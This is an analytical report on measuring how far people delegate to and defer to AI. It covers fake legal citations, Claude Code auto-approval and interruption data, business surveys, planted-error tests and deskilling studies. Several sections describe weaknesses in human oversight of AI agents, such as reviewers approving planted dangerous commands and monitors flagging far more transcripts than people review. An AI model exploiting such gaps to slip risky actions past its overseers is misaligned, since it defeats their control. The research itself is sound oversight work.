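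A lawyer may cite a case invented by AI without having deliberately consulted AI. In November 2026, the blog post *AI 'hallucinations' in court?* (2026) quoted a Guardian report about a senior crown prosecutor in England who had cited a non-existent case. The newspaper understood that the reference came from an AI answer that appeared in an internet search. A survey asking whether prosecutors use chatbots could easily have missed this incident.

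The number of documented court cases involving AI-generated fake legal content has grown quickly. It was 129 in about May 2025, according to The Decoder's *Lawyers submitted AI-generated fake legal content in at least 129 documented court cases*. By 10 October 2026 it was 2,184, including 1,492 American cases, according to Vaquill (2026), a company that sells legal software. In late November, Robert (2026), in *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*, put it at 2,334. But the number of new cases per quarter has been falling, from 462 in the first quarter of 2026 to 435 in the second and 376 in the third, with 117 so far in the fourth.

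Some of this fall may be temporary. Between October and late November the database grew by about 150 cases, more than the 117 it held for the whole fourth quarter, so at least some of the new cases must date from earlier periods. The figures for recent quarters will probably rise as Charlotin finds more decisions. Courts also take time to rule, so the count lags behind the filings.

Charlotin attributes the decline largely to better AI models and tools. If he is right, the decline says little about whether lawyers have become more careful. The yearly count is the product of five quantities:

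count = filings × share drafted with AI × share of those drafts with an invented citation × share of those that nobody corrects × share of those that a court writes about

In the hypothetical court system below, AI use doubles, the models improve and courts become slightly better at noticing errors. People also check drafts less carefully, and let through 20% of those that contain invented citations, up from 10%.

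| | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Filings | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Drafted with AI | 200,000 | 400,000 |
| Drafts with an invented citation | 10,000 | 4,000 |
| Filed with the citation uncorrected | 1,000 | 800 |
| Noted in a court decision | 400 | 360 |

The published count falls by 10% even though the rate at which people miss the errors doubles. With other numbers, the count could rise while people check more. The database contains only the last row. To measure checking, a researcher would need to use the third row, the number of drafts that contained an invented citation before review, as the denominator.

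Detection varies in ways unrelated to lawyers' behaviour. Charlotin finds cases through referrals, targeted searches and automated extraction, and his coverage is best in the United States, where court records are easier to obtain. Publicity probably brings more referrals. The database includes only decisions that discuss AI use in more than a passing reference, so the count will fall if judges come to see invented cases as routine and dismiss them in a sentence. The blog post *Database of AI hallucinations in legal filings* (2026) notes that Charlotin offers a paid tool for checking references. This gives him a commercial interest in the problem, but he told Robert that he doesn't think there are that many cases, all things considered.

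A better indicator would use a random sample of filings each year. Free Law Project, the nonprofit that published Hicks's article, builds free tools for checking AI's work against real court records. Researchers could use such tools to check every citation in the sample, whether or not a judge had noticed a problem, so that changes in detection would not affect the results. They could report separate rates for lawyers and for people representing themselves. A legal software supplier could find the missing denominator by comparing the drafts its AI produced with the versions its customers filed, if those customers agreed.

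Neither method would catch a real case that fails to support the argument, or an argument that subtly harms the client, which Hicks lists among AI's other mistakes. To find those errors, a lawyer has to read the case and understand the dispute. If better models stop inventing cases but keep misreading them, the count could approach zero even if lawyers check less than they do now.

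## Delegation of work to AI agents

AI agents are AI systems with tools that let them act, for example by editing files, running programs or sending messages. A lawyer who gets cases from a chatbot still has to put them in a brief and file it, but an agent can take steps like these itself. Someone who gives an agent a task also delegates the steps needed to complete it, and the software usually logs what the agent did and when a person stepped in. These logs are more detailed than most court or hospital records, but they come mainly from programming, and the companies that sell the agents hold most of them.

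People can delegate work to an AI agent without deferring to its judgment. A programmer who lets an agent work alone for an hour, then reads every change and runs the tests, has delegated the coding but still judges whether the code is good. A programmer who approves each of the agent's steps without reading it defers more, even though they delegate less.

### What the logs can count

| Measure | What it counts | Out of |
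|---|---|---|
| Whole-task share | Conversations in which the user hands over a task with little back-and-forth | All conversations |
| Auto-approval share | Sessions in which the agent never has to ask permission | All sessions |
| Interruption rate | Turns in which the user stops the agent while it is working | All turns |
| Running time | Time until the agent finishes, asks a question or the user stops it | Each turn |
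| Approval rate | Permission prompts that the user accepts | All prompts shown |

A turn is the work that follows one instruction, and a session usually contains several turns. The approval rate is one minus the override rate, so it also depends on how good the agent's proposals are. It excludes steps that users have already delegated by turning off approval prompts.

### More auto-approval and more interruptions

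The fullest evidence comes from Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026), a study of Claude Code, the company's programming agent. At the time, Claude Code asked for permission before each action unless the user changed the settings. Users with fewer than 50 sessions turned on full auto-approval in about 20% of sessions, while those who had reached 750 sessions did so in over 40%.

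More experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for users with around 10 sessions.

Anthropic interprets the two trends as a change in how people supervise. A new user who approves every action has little reason to interrupt, because she can reject any action before it runs. An experienced user lets the agent run and steps in when something goes wrong. Interrupting at the right moment requires attention, so the rise in interruptions is evidence that experienced users have not simply stopped supervising.

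A higher interruption rate after users switch to auto-approval does not show that they supervise the agent as much as before. An interruption may replace a refusal that the user would once have made at a prompt, so a fair comparison counts both. Suppose a new user sees five prompts per turn and refuses 3% of them. She will refuse at least one prompt in about 14% of turns, and she interrupts in another few per cent. If she later switches to auto-approval and interrupts in 9% of turns, she intervenes less often overall, even though she interrupts more often.

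Many interruptions also happen for reasons other than catching mistakes. In about 32%, the user supplied missing technical context or corrections, but 17% happened because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 7% because the user had enough help to continue alone. If those proportions are the same for all users, interruptions to correct or inform Claude rise from about 1.6% of turns to 2.9%.

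Differences between users could explain part of both trends. The figures cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by the study's publication had averaged about five a day. Such heavy users may have been more willing to delegate from the start. They may also attempt harder tasks, which need more human input. Following the same people over time, and comparing interruptions in sessions with and without auto-approval, would help separate these explanations.

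Anthropic also examined the actions of agents that its customers build through its API, which connects Claude to other companies' software. Claude classified 87% of actions on the simplest tasks as involving a person, but only 67% on the most complex. One reason for the difference is that approving every step takes too long when a task has hundreds of them. Anthropic treats these figures as upper bounds because Claude sometimes detected a person where there was none, but Anthropic could not see whether a customer's staff reviewed the work later.

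Among Anthropic's employees, the average number of human interventions per Claude Code session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while Claude's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. Employees may have intervened less because Claude needed less correction.

### Running time and who makes the decisions

The time an agent works alone is one measure of delegation, and it depends heavily on which turns are counted. The median Claude Code turn lasted about 45 seconds and hardly changed over several months. The 99.9th percentile, the length that only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026.

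The rise was smooth even when Anthropic released new models, so better models probably don't explain all of it. Anthropic suggests that heavy users came to trust the agent more, gave it more ambitious tasks, or benefited from improvements to the product. The longest turns became somewhat shorter after mid-January. By mid-February the number of users had doubled, and people returning from holiday may have switched from hobby projects to narrower tasks at work.

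Running time also depends on how fast the model produces output. Anthropic sells a mode in which one of its models produces output 2.5 times as fast. If an entire 45-minute turn sped up by that much, it would take 18 minutes, though the user would have delegated the same work.

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) measures delegation by counting actions and decisions instead of minutes. It covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. On average, each instruction led to around 10 actions, such as reading a file or running a command.

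Claude also listed the meaningful decisions in each session and judged who had made them. Users made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to build and what counts as finished, but only about 20% of the execution decisions, such as which files to change and what code to write. Claude took about 16 actions per instruction when it made most of the planning decisions, and about eight when the user kept control of execution.

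Users' share of planning decisions is probably the best of these measures for tracking deference. A lawyer who cannot program has no judgment to replace when Claude chooses a programming language, but she can judge which clauses a contract needs. If she let Claude choose the clauses and did not check them, she would be deferring. A steady fall in users' share of planning decisions would therefore matter more than a rise in the number of actions.

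People who knew more about the task delegated more of the work. Claude took about five actions per instruction when the user appeared to be a novice and 12 when the user appeared to be an expert. Expert sessions were also about twice as likely to end in verifiable success, such as code that passed its tests. This suggests that much of the delegation is skilled and sensible. But the expertise rating depends partly on what users ask Claude to verify and whether they correct it. A senior engineer who stopped asking for checks and making corrections might be rated as less expert, so the rating is a poor way to find experts who have become careless.

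The study also excludes sessions that run without a person taking part, although Anthropic describes them as a substantial share of activity. If people move their most routine work into those sessions, the sessions studied could show steady human control even as people delegate more work overall.

### The automated share of chats

The Anthropic Economic Index, a series of reports on how people use Claude, provides a longer record. Claude sorts conversations into five types, which the reports combine into two groups. "Automation" covers directive conversations, in which the user hands over a task with little back-and-forth, and feedback loops, in which the user hands over a task but gives feedback as needed. "Augmentation" covers learning, working on a task together, and asking Claude to check the user's own work.

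In September 2025, *The Anthropic Economic Index report* (Appel, McCrory and colleagues, 2025) found that automation had overtaken augmentation for the first time. Appel and colleagues suggested that users might be growing more confident about delegating, or that better models needed fewer corrections. The next report (Anthropic, 2026) found that automation's lead had disappeared within three months.

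| Chats from | Directive | All automated | Augmented |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 to January 2025 | 27% | 41% | 56% |
| August 2025 | 39% | 49% | 47% |
| November 2025 | 32% | 45% | 52% |

Anthropic believes that the underlying trend is still towards automation and that the August figure overstated its speed. It adds that new features, such as file creation and memory that persists between chats, may have encouraged people to work with Claude more collaboratively.

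The measured share of automated chats depends partly on which model classifies them. Appel and colleagues classified the August chats twice. Claude Sonnet 4 rated 49% of them as automated, while the older Sonnet 3.7 rated 45% that way. This four-point gap is as large as the fall between August and November, when Anthropic switched to a third model. The change of classifier could also explain about half of the eight-point rise before August. The direction of that rise is more certain, because directive use rose noticeably across many occupations even when the older model classified the chats.

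For February 2026, Anthropic reports that augmentation in chats rose slightly again and that users gave Claude more autonomy, rated on a 1-to-5 scale introduced in its January report. Both can rise together because they measure different things, and the autonomy rating is closer to deference. A request to translate a paragraph into French counts as automated because the user hands over the whole task, but it leaves Claude few decisions. A long exchange about a business plan may count as augmentation even if Claude makes many of the choices.

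Programming tasks were also moving from the chat product, Claude.ai, to the API, which carries a large volume of Claude Code traffic. From August 2025 to February 2026, the share of tasks in computing and mathematics fell by 18% in chats and rose by 14% in API traffic.

This movement can lower the automated share of both chat and API use without anyone delegating less. In August 2025, 77% of API use was automated, compared with roughly half of chat use. If 60% of the programming work that moved from chats to the API was automated, the move would lower both averages. Anthropic found a sharp fall in API automation in February, although it does not attribute the fall to this movement. Counting tasks across all products together would remove this effect, but the result would still depend on the unit counted, because Claude Code splits one job into many small API calls.

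The mix of conversations changed for other reasons too. Coursework fell from 19% of conversations in November to 12% in February, partly because students in some countries were on holiday. Personal use rose from 35% to 42% over the same period. New users brought more casual questions, such as requests for sports scores.

The link between experience and delegation seems to be different in chats than in Claude Code. In chats, people who had signed up at least six months earlier were much less likely than newer users to hand over whole tasks and more likely to work through them with Claude. Their conversations were also more successful. Those who found Claude disappointing had probably stopped using it, so the difference may not reflect learning. Still, it is evidence against a general rule that people delegate more as they get used to AI.

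Anthropic changed its methods again for the latest report, from June 2026. It replaced one-week samples with continuous sampling and combined chats with sessions in Cowork, its agent for general office work. It also began classifying what each conversation produced. The report's main findings no longer include an overall automated share, so the series above cannot be extended directly.

The June report instead compares products, and it rated autonomy higher in Claude Code than in chat and Cowork for 26 of 31 kinds of output. The average gap across all conversations was 0.37 points. About a third of that gap came from people producing different things in each product, and the rest came from people delegating more in Claude Code when producing the same kind of output. For blog posts and articles, the median conversation in chat or Cowork took 13 rounds, while the median Claude Code session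 contained a single human prompt.

Some gap remained when both products used the same class of model, so Claude Code users' choice of more capable models does not fully explain it. People who use Claude Code may be more willing to delegate, but its design probably encourages delegation too. If so, a company could increase delegation by moving customers from a chat window to an agent.

### When Claude Code stopped asking

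On 14 August 2026, Anthropic began making "auto mode" the default for new Claude Code sessions on most of its individual and team plans. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), an automated check reviews each action in place of the user, allowing safe actions and blocking risky ones. When it blocks an action, Claude tries another approach or asks the user. Users who had already set their own default kept it, and large organisations had to opt in at first. In late October, Anthropic began extending the new default to most of its other Claude apps.

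The change makes the auto-approval share a poor indicator of deference. Before August, a session ran without step-by-step approval only if the user had chosen to give up the prompts. Afterwards, the user might just have left the settings alone. Delegation did increase, since an AI now checks steps that people used to approve, but Anthropic made that choice for most of them. A chart spanning August would show a sharp rise in delegation, but readers could infer almost nothing from it about users' attitudes.

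The approval rate also stops being comparable over time, because the mix of prompts changes. Suppose users once saw 1,000 prompts and refused 30, an approval rate of 97%. If the automated check then handles 900 routine actions and users refuse the same 30 of the remaining 100 prompts, their approval rate falls to 70%. Users would appear much more careful even though their behavior had not changed.

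The real approval rate before the change was also 97%. Anthropic argues that a rate this high suggests many users click without reading, but the rate alone cannot establish that, since most of the commands were probably safe. Most reviewers in Anthropic's planted-error test approved a dangerous command, which is better evidence.

Users were much more demanding about plans, rejecting 39% of those Claude submitted for approval. Reading a plan takes more effort than clicking past a command, but plans come up less often and concern what the user wants, which the user knows best. Users may also reject a plan because they have thought of something to add, so the 39% is not the rate at which they catch errors. Even so, the contrast suggests that people who approve commands out of habit can still exercise judgment about the work as a whole. This fits the finding that users make most planning decisions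 but few execution decisions.

Many people had stopped reviewing commands before Anthropic changed the default. In June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written rules that approved some commands in advance, and most of these users had rules broad enough to let Claude run almost anything. That share was growing by about one percentage point a week. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off entirely. The 97% figure therefore covers only the prompts that people still saw, and it could have fallen if the least careful users turned them off first.

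Auto mode became the default for individual users in August, while large organisations kept the old default for longer. Anthropic could therefore study the effect of the prompts by comparing how often people in each group reviewed or reversed Claude's finished work before and after the change. If individual users began to review finished code more closely, they had moved their checking to a later stage. Otherwise, the total amount of checking had probably fallen.

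Anthropic could continue the series by reporting how many people switch back to manual approval, since that is still a deliberate choice. The plan rejection rate should also be more comparable before and after the change, if Claude keeps presenting plans in the same circumstances.

### Business surveys

Official surveys cover companies that use any AI product, rather than only one seller's customers. The US Census Bureau asks a sample of businesses every two weeks whether they used AI in the previous two weeks. *AI and Employment* (Tabarrok, 2026) reports that 3.7% said yes in September 2023 and about 10% in late 2025, after which the figure jumped to about 18%.

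The jump came from a change in the survey question. Until November 2025, the bureau asked about using AI "in producing goods or services", and since then it has asked about using AI in any business function. A company that used AI only to write marketing emails might have answered no to the first version and yes to the second. Allen (2026), in *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, calculates that the change raised the reported rate by 47% in professional services and by 159% in manufacturing, so no single adjustment would make the old and new figures comparable.

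Use has kept growing under the new wording, from 17.3% of businesses in November 2025 to 24.6% in early October 2026, according to a chart of the bureau's data in Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*. On 19 October, the bureau changed the question again, replacing "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" because of an executive order (Willison, 2026, *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*). The new question also explains that the term used to be AI and gives a longer list of examples. Either addition could change some answers.

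Surveys taken at about the same time also give very different levels, depending on what they count.

| Survey | When | What it counts | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Census Bureau business survey | December 2025 | Firms using AI | 18% |
| The same survey's AI supplement | November 2025 to January 2026 | Firms using AI, weighted by number of employees | 32% |
| Real-Time Population Survey | November 2025 | Workers who use generative AI at work | 41% |
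| Census Bureau household survey | March 2026 | Workers who have used AI for at least one of 11 tasks | 55% |
| Survey of Business Uncertainty | November 2025 | Firms using AI according to executives, weighted by number of employees | 78% |

The supplement's results come from *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), and the household figure comes from the U.S. Census Bureau's *About a Third of Workers Who Used AI in the Last Week* (2026). Allen thinks most of the difference between the other three surveys' results comes from whom they sample and what they count. Large firms use AI more and employ more people. If one firm with 91 employees uses AI and nine firms with one employee each do not, 10% of firms use AI but 91% of employees work at a firm that does. Executives may also feel pressure to report that their company uses AI.

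Adoption rates do not measure how much work people delegate to AI. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in four countries and found that 69% of firms used AI. More than two thirds of the executives used it regularly, but average use was 1.5 hours a week. A company can therefore count as an adopter even if its managers do nearly all their work without AI.

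The supplement comes closest to measuring delegation. Among firms that used AI, 66% said they used it only to help with tasks that workers still performed. If the bureau repeated this question with the same wording, a fall in that share would be evidence that companies were handing more work over to AI. But the person completing the survey may not know how employees use AI, and a firm whose staff sign every AI draft without reading it could truthfully say that AI only assists them.

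### When agents produce more than people can read

Anthropic is an example of what may happen when a company delegates heavily to AI agents. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon et al., 2026) reports that by August 2026, agents were working six hours for every hour employees worked. Even non-technical employees would have needed half their working week to read everything their agents produced.

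The volume of agents' output limits how much of it people can check. If an employee could read all of an agent's output in half a week and the output then quadrupled, she could read only half of it even if she did nothing else. Her verification rate would have to fall, however conscientious she was. Employees have responded by building tools to monitor their agents. These tools can help them find the work that most needs checking, but an employee who relies on an AI-written summary of the agents' work is trusting another AI output.

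*'An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention'* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that 80% of delays in Claude sessions at Anthropic came from agents waiting for human input. A company that wants faster work has a reason to remove some of those pauses, as Anthropic did in Claude Code. The share of delays caused by waiting for people could therefore be an early sign of pressure to delegate more, though a company might hire reviewers instead.

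Anthropic is an unusual workplace because its staff get new models early and many of them build AI. In interviews for Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026), people at 58 companies that use Claude said that the most valuable uses often involved changing roles and workplaces to suit AI, which suggests that other companies are reorganising too. The interviews cannot show how common this is, because every company was already a customer.

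### Relying on sellers' figures

Most of the evidence on agents comes from Anthropic, which chooses what to measure and when to change the method. Axios' *Anthropic study says job impact is more evolution than apocalypse* (2026) points out that the company benefits from presenting its technology as revolutionary. It also benefits from showing that customers remain in control, and it published the 97% approval rate in an announcement defending its decision to remove most prompts. These interests do not make the figures wrong, and Anthropic also published the fall in the automated share of chats, which does not fit a simple account of growing autonomy.

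Outsiders cannot check the classifications against the conversations, which Anthropic keeps private to protect its users. Claude does most of the classifying, including judgments about whether Claude or the user made a decision. If newer versions of Claude judge differently, that alone will change the measured trend. Whenever it switches models, Anthropic could reduce this problem by having the old and new models classify the same sample, as Appel and colleagues did in 2025.

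Data from other companies are less informative about supervision. OpenAI's usage statistics do not show how closely people check what ChatGPT does for them. Anthropic cites an analysis of usage data from Perplexity, an AI search company, in which productivity and learning tasks were the most common. It also cites a 2025 study by Sarkar, who found that experienced developers were more likely to accept code written by agents. That matches the rise in auto-approval among experienced Claude Code users, but experienced developers may also accept more code because they give agents clearer instructions and get better code back.

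Researchers can study public software projects without relying on data from the companies that sell agents. On GitHub, a site for sharing code, programmers often propose changes that others can review before adding them to a project, and the discussion stays visible. Researchers could sample changes written by agents each year and record how many received a substantive human comment or revision before someone accepted them. This measure would miss people who read a change without commenting or revising it, and many agent-written changes aren't labeled as such. But it would cover agents from every company, and it would not depend on whether the agent had asked permission while working.

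## Testing whether people still catch errors and can work without AI

Comments on agent-written code show that someone looked at it, but not whether they would have noticed a serious mistake. Evaluators can measure this more directly with a planted-error test, in which they insert known errors into the work people review and record the share caught. In a withdrawal test, they take the AI away and compare people's performance with an earlier baseline.

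A planted-error test mainly measures whether people check the AI's output, while a withdrawal test measures how well they can still work without it. A radiologist who no longer looks at scans will miss planted errors, but she may still read scans well when the software goes down. If she has lost the ability to read them, she is no longer deferring in the strict sense, because she has no judgment of her own to set aside. Giving the same people both tests helps distinguish these cases.

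| | Unaided work as good as before | Unaided work worse than before |
|---|---|---|
| Catches as many planted errors | Still checks and is still able to | Still checks, perhaps with other tools, but is losing skill |
| Catches fewer planted errors | Can judge but checks less, a sign of growing deference | May no longer be able to judge, a sign of dependence |

According to *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, how well oversight works depends on whether errors are detectable, whether the overseer can identify them and whether the available interventions work. A change in the share of planted errors that people catch is therefore evidence about their checking only if the errors stay equally difficult to catch.

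### Fictional threats in airport baggage

Airports have the longest experience with planted errors. Route Fifty's *Is that a gun or just a security test?* (2000) described the US aviation regulator's plan to add threat image projection to baggage scanners. The system shows screeners images of fictional weapons at random and records their responses. Real bombs and guns are so rare that an airport would otherwise have little idea whether its screeners could spot one.

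The software adds a prerecorded X-ray image of a threat to the scans of 1% to 4% of passengers' bags. A screener who suspects a threat presses a button, and the system immediately reveals whether the threat was fictional. If it was, the screener examines the bag again without it; otherwise, staff inspect the bag further. European Union rules require extra training for screeners who catch too few of the fictional threats.

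Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, analysed about 1.2 million of these tests, taken by 728 screeners at a European airport between 2015 and 2019. The average share of projected images that screeners caught rose over the four years to roughly 90%. When auditors tried to carry real prohibited items through the same airport in their baggage, screeners caught 79%. Screeners who did better on the projected images were also more likely to catch the auditors. The images are reasonable for comparing screeners, but they overstate how many real threats an airport would stop, probably because some look artificial and are too easy.

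The rise to 90% may reflect better screening, but Buser and colleagues could not rule out that screeners had come to recognise the images. The airport replaced at least 10% of the images each year, so many of them stayed in use for a long time. Anyone who plants errors in AI output will face the same problem, because reviewers can memorise reused errors and new ones may be easier or harder to catch. An evaluator could test each new batch on people outside the organisation to match its difficulty to the last.

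Judging one person also takes many tests. In the first half-year, an airport needed 93 tests per screener before 70% of the variation in scores reflected real differences between people. By the last half-year it needed 189, because most screeners were scoring near the top and differed less. Reaching 90% would have taken 728 tests, more than any screener saw in that half-year. Measuring a whole group takes fewer tests per person. If 40 reviewers each receive five planted errors and catch 80% overall, the margin of error is about 6 percentage points.

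The catch rate also depends on how long people have been working. CASRA's *Science Security* (2018), a newsletter from a Swiss security research centre, cites a study in which busy screeners' detection began to fall after ten minutes and then fell faster. The European Union limits screeners to 20 minutes at a time, although *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints* notes that little is known about how performance changes during those 20 minutes.

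### Planting errors in AI output

*A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* proposes a rubber-stamping test that would apply the same approach to people who oversee AI. According to one reply, such tests will concentrate on failures that are expected and easy to set up. For example, a hospital can plant a drug dose that is ten times too high, but it would struggle to plant a subtly unwise treatment plan, because experts might disagree about whether it was wrong.

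Anthropic reported in 2026 that 1,053 paid testers caught 13.6% of the dangerous commands planted among an AI agent's requests for approval. They caught about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose from a mistake than ordinary users, but they knew that someone was evaluating them, which should have made them more careful. The study is strong evidence that people can approve harmful actions without noticing, but a single round of testing cannot show whether they are getting worse at catching them. Each tester saw only one planted command, so the fall over longer sessions comes from comparing different people, and those who worked through requests quickly may have been less careful from the start.

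People can miss an error even when they check. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a controlled study in which 36 people oversaw a coding agent. They missed silent defects but felt confident because they had run generic checks, which did not expose the faults. A log would still have recorded them as checking. An evaluator could investigate why reviewers miss errors by giving the same work to similar reviewers and telling them that something is wrong. If they find the errors easily, the usual reviewers are probably not looking hard enough. If they also miss them, the task may be beyond human review in the time allowed.

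Catch rates also need to be read alongside false alarms, since a reviewer who rejects everything will catch every planted error. Psychologists combine the two in a measure of sensitivity:

sensitivity = z(share of wrong items flagged) − z(share of sound items flagged)

Here *z* converts a share into a position on the normal curve. Suppose reviewers flag 80% of planted errors and 10% of sound items, giving a sensitivity of 2.12. A year later they flag 60% of the errors and 3% of the sound items, giving 2.13. They can tell good work from bad about as well as before, but they have become more reluctant to object. They could be deferring to the AI, or responding sensibly to an AI that makes fewer mistakes. Measuring this change requires planting items known to be sound as well as items known to be wrong.

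The result of a planted-error test depends on where the evaluator plants the error. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) reports that automated monitors at Anthropic flag roughly 100,000 transcripts of AI activity a week, of which people review about 50. An error planted among those 50 would test the human reviewers, while one planted in the original activity would test the whole system and could go uncaught without any person having seen it. A company that reported only its reviewers' catch rate could show a high rate while people reviewed an ever smaller share of the work.

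### Endoscopists before and after AI

The adenoma detection rate is the share of colonoscopies that find at least one adenoma, a growth in the bowel that can become cancerous. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish clinics that in late 2021 introduced AI to mark suspected growths on the screen. The clinics were in a trial that switched the AI on or off according to the date, so their doctors still performed some colonoscopies without it.

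The researchers compared unassisted colonoscopies from the three months before the AI was introduced with those from the three months after. All 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had 28 years of experience on average. Their detection rate fell from 28.4% of 795 procedures to 22.4% of 648, a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The drop remained statistically significant after adjustment for patients' age and sex. However, the number of advanced adenomas found per colonoscopy hardly changed.

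The clinics' workload also rose, from 795 colonoscopies in the first period to 1,382 in the second, including those done with AI. Budzyń and colleagues explain that Poland had suspended its screening programme, which freed the clinics to see more patients from their waiting lists. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, suggests that busier or more tired doctors might have found fewer adenomas. He also doubts that such experienced doctors could lose their skill in three months, and thinks they may have changed their habits instead.

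*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) reports a prospective trial at three Norwegian clinics. Thirteen doctors performed 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it and after they lost it. The trial counted colonoscopies that found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more, so its rates are not directly comparable with the Polish rates.

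| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | Without AI, after exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, experienced (19) | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% |
| Norway, experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Norway, less experienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither Norwegian group's rate changed significantly between the first and last phases. Pedersen and colleagues suggest this might be because the Norwegian doctors had stopped using AI altogether, while the Polish doctors were still using it on other days. If people pay less attention when they are used to having help but recover once it is gone, the Polish result would reflect a temporary habit more than lost skill.

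But the Norwegian trial does not rule out a real loss. Its confidence interval for the experienced doctors includes a fall from 28% to about 23%, nearly as large as the Polish one. AI also did not measurably help those doctors, so they may never have relied on it enough to lose any skill.

Randomised trials have found that this kind of AI raises detection by about 8 points on average, yet the Polish doctors' adenoma detection rate was lower with AI (25.3%) than before it was introduced (28.4%). Budzyń and colleagues suggest that earlier trials may have exaggerated AI's benefits because exposure to it had made doctors worse when they worked without it. But a heavier workload or a change in patients could have lowered detection with and without AI, which would make the 6-point drop a poor estimate of lost skill. The fall in detection with AI was not statistically significant, so these data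 are not enough to tell which explanation is right.

Other evidence is more reassuring. Pedersen and colleagues describe a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues in which doctors' unassisted detection held up after AI was introduced. The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* treats this result as good news, but ordinary learning over three years could hide a loss of skill. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) reports better results among doctors who had trained with AI, but the study included only six doctors. *Augmentation or erosion?* found direct evidence of deskilling among clinicians only in the Polish study. Loss of skill among experienced doctors is therefore plausible but not established.

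### Students who lose access to a chatbot

A randomly assigned control group removes many of these doubts. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment with nearly 1,000 students at a Turkish high school. In each of four 90-minute sessions, a teacher reviewed a mathematics topic, then students practised problems and took an exam without books or computers. During practice, some classes had a plain chatbot based on GPT-4, some had a version that gave hints instead of answers, and the rest had only their books and notes.

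The plain chatbot raised practice scores by 48%, and the version that gave hints raised them by 127%. In the exam, students who had practised with the plain chatbot scored 17% lower than those who had practised without AI, a drop of about 5 points from an average of 32 on a 100-point scale. Students who had received hints did about as well as those who had practised without AI.

*Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, an earlier version of the paper, examines why students who used the plain chatbot had lower exam scores. The chatbot gave the right answer only 51% of the time, but its mistakes did not seem to be the main reason. Students most often just asked it for the answer, so they missed the practice. They also did not realise that they had learned less, so a survey asking people whether AI has weakened their skills could miss the effect.

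These students were still learning the material, so the experiment shows that they gained less skill, not that they lost existing skill. The exam also came straight after practice, and the chatbot was far weaker than current models. A more accurate chatbot would presumably raise practice scores further, but students who copied its answers would still miss the practice.

Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, tested adults on fractions, which most already knew how to do. In the first experiment, participants worked on 12 problems with or without a chatbot based on GPT-5. The researchers then removed the chatbot without warning and gave everyone three more problems. People who had used AI solved 57% of these, compared with 74% for the others, and skipped nearly twice as many. The true gap is probably smaller, because the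 researchers excluded people who did badly on the first 12 problems, and weak participants with the chatbot could avoid exclusion by copying its answers.

In a second experiment, with 585 people in the final analysis, exclusions were based on a test taken before anyone had AI. The gap shrank to 71% against 77%, and the difference in skipping was no longer statistically significant. People who said they had mainly asked the chatbot for answers solved 65%, while those who had asked for hints solved 76%. People chose how to use the chatbot, so it may not have caused the difference between those two groups.

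All of this happened within about 15 minutes, which is too short a time for anyone to forget fractions. The participants had missed some practice, and some may not have wanted to try after being given answers, especially as their pay did not depend on their score. A withdrawal test therefore measures effort and adjustment as well as ability. To separate ability from the other two, an evaluator could give people time to get used to working alone, pay them for right answers and test them again after a few weeks.

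The design of the AI can also affect the results. The Hechinger Report describes a 2026 experiment in which students on a five-month online course did better in the final exam when an AI tutor adjusted the difficulty of their practice problems than when the problems came in a fixed order. If schools moved from chatbots that give answers to tutors that make students work through problems, scores on withdrawal tests could improve even as AI use rose.

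### Outages as natural experiments

When an AI service fails, its users have to work without it, so their performance can be studied without a researcher removing the tool. An employer could compare their output and errors during the outage with their own from the same hours in earlier weeks, and with those of colleagues whose tools still worked. If users of the failed service completed 30% fewer tasks than usual and the colleagues completed 5% fewer, the outage would account for a drop of roughly 25 percentage points. A larger drop in a similar outage a year later would suggest that people had become more dependent on the service.

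People can become more dependent on AI without losing skill. They may have moved more of their work to it, or they may choose to wait out an outage. A programmer can postpone a task for two hours with little harm, and someone with a second chatbot can switch to it. Outages are therefore a better test of skill where work cannot wait, but in those settings other conditions are often abnormal too. In the Science Media Centre's collection of comments, the computer scientist Catherine Menon says doctors might suddenly lose AI because of cyber-attacks or compromised IT systems. Such an attack could also cut off patients' records, and that might explain any rise in mistakes.

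Most outages are also too short to reveal a change in a rare outcome. Detecting a fall in adenoma detection from 28% to 22% would take about 800 colonoscopies with AI available and 800 without it. One clinic could not perform 800 colonoscopies during an afternoon's outage, but a large hospital network might reach that number by combining many outages.

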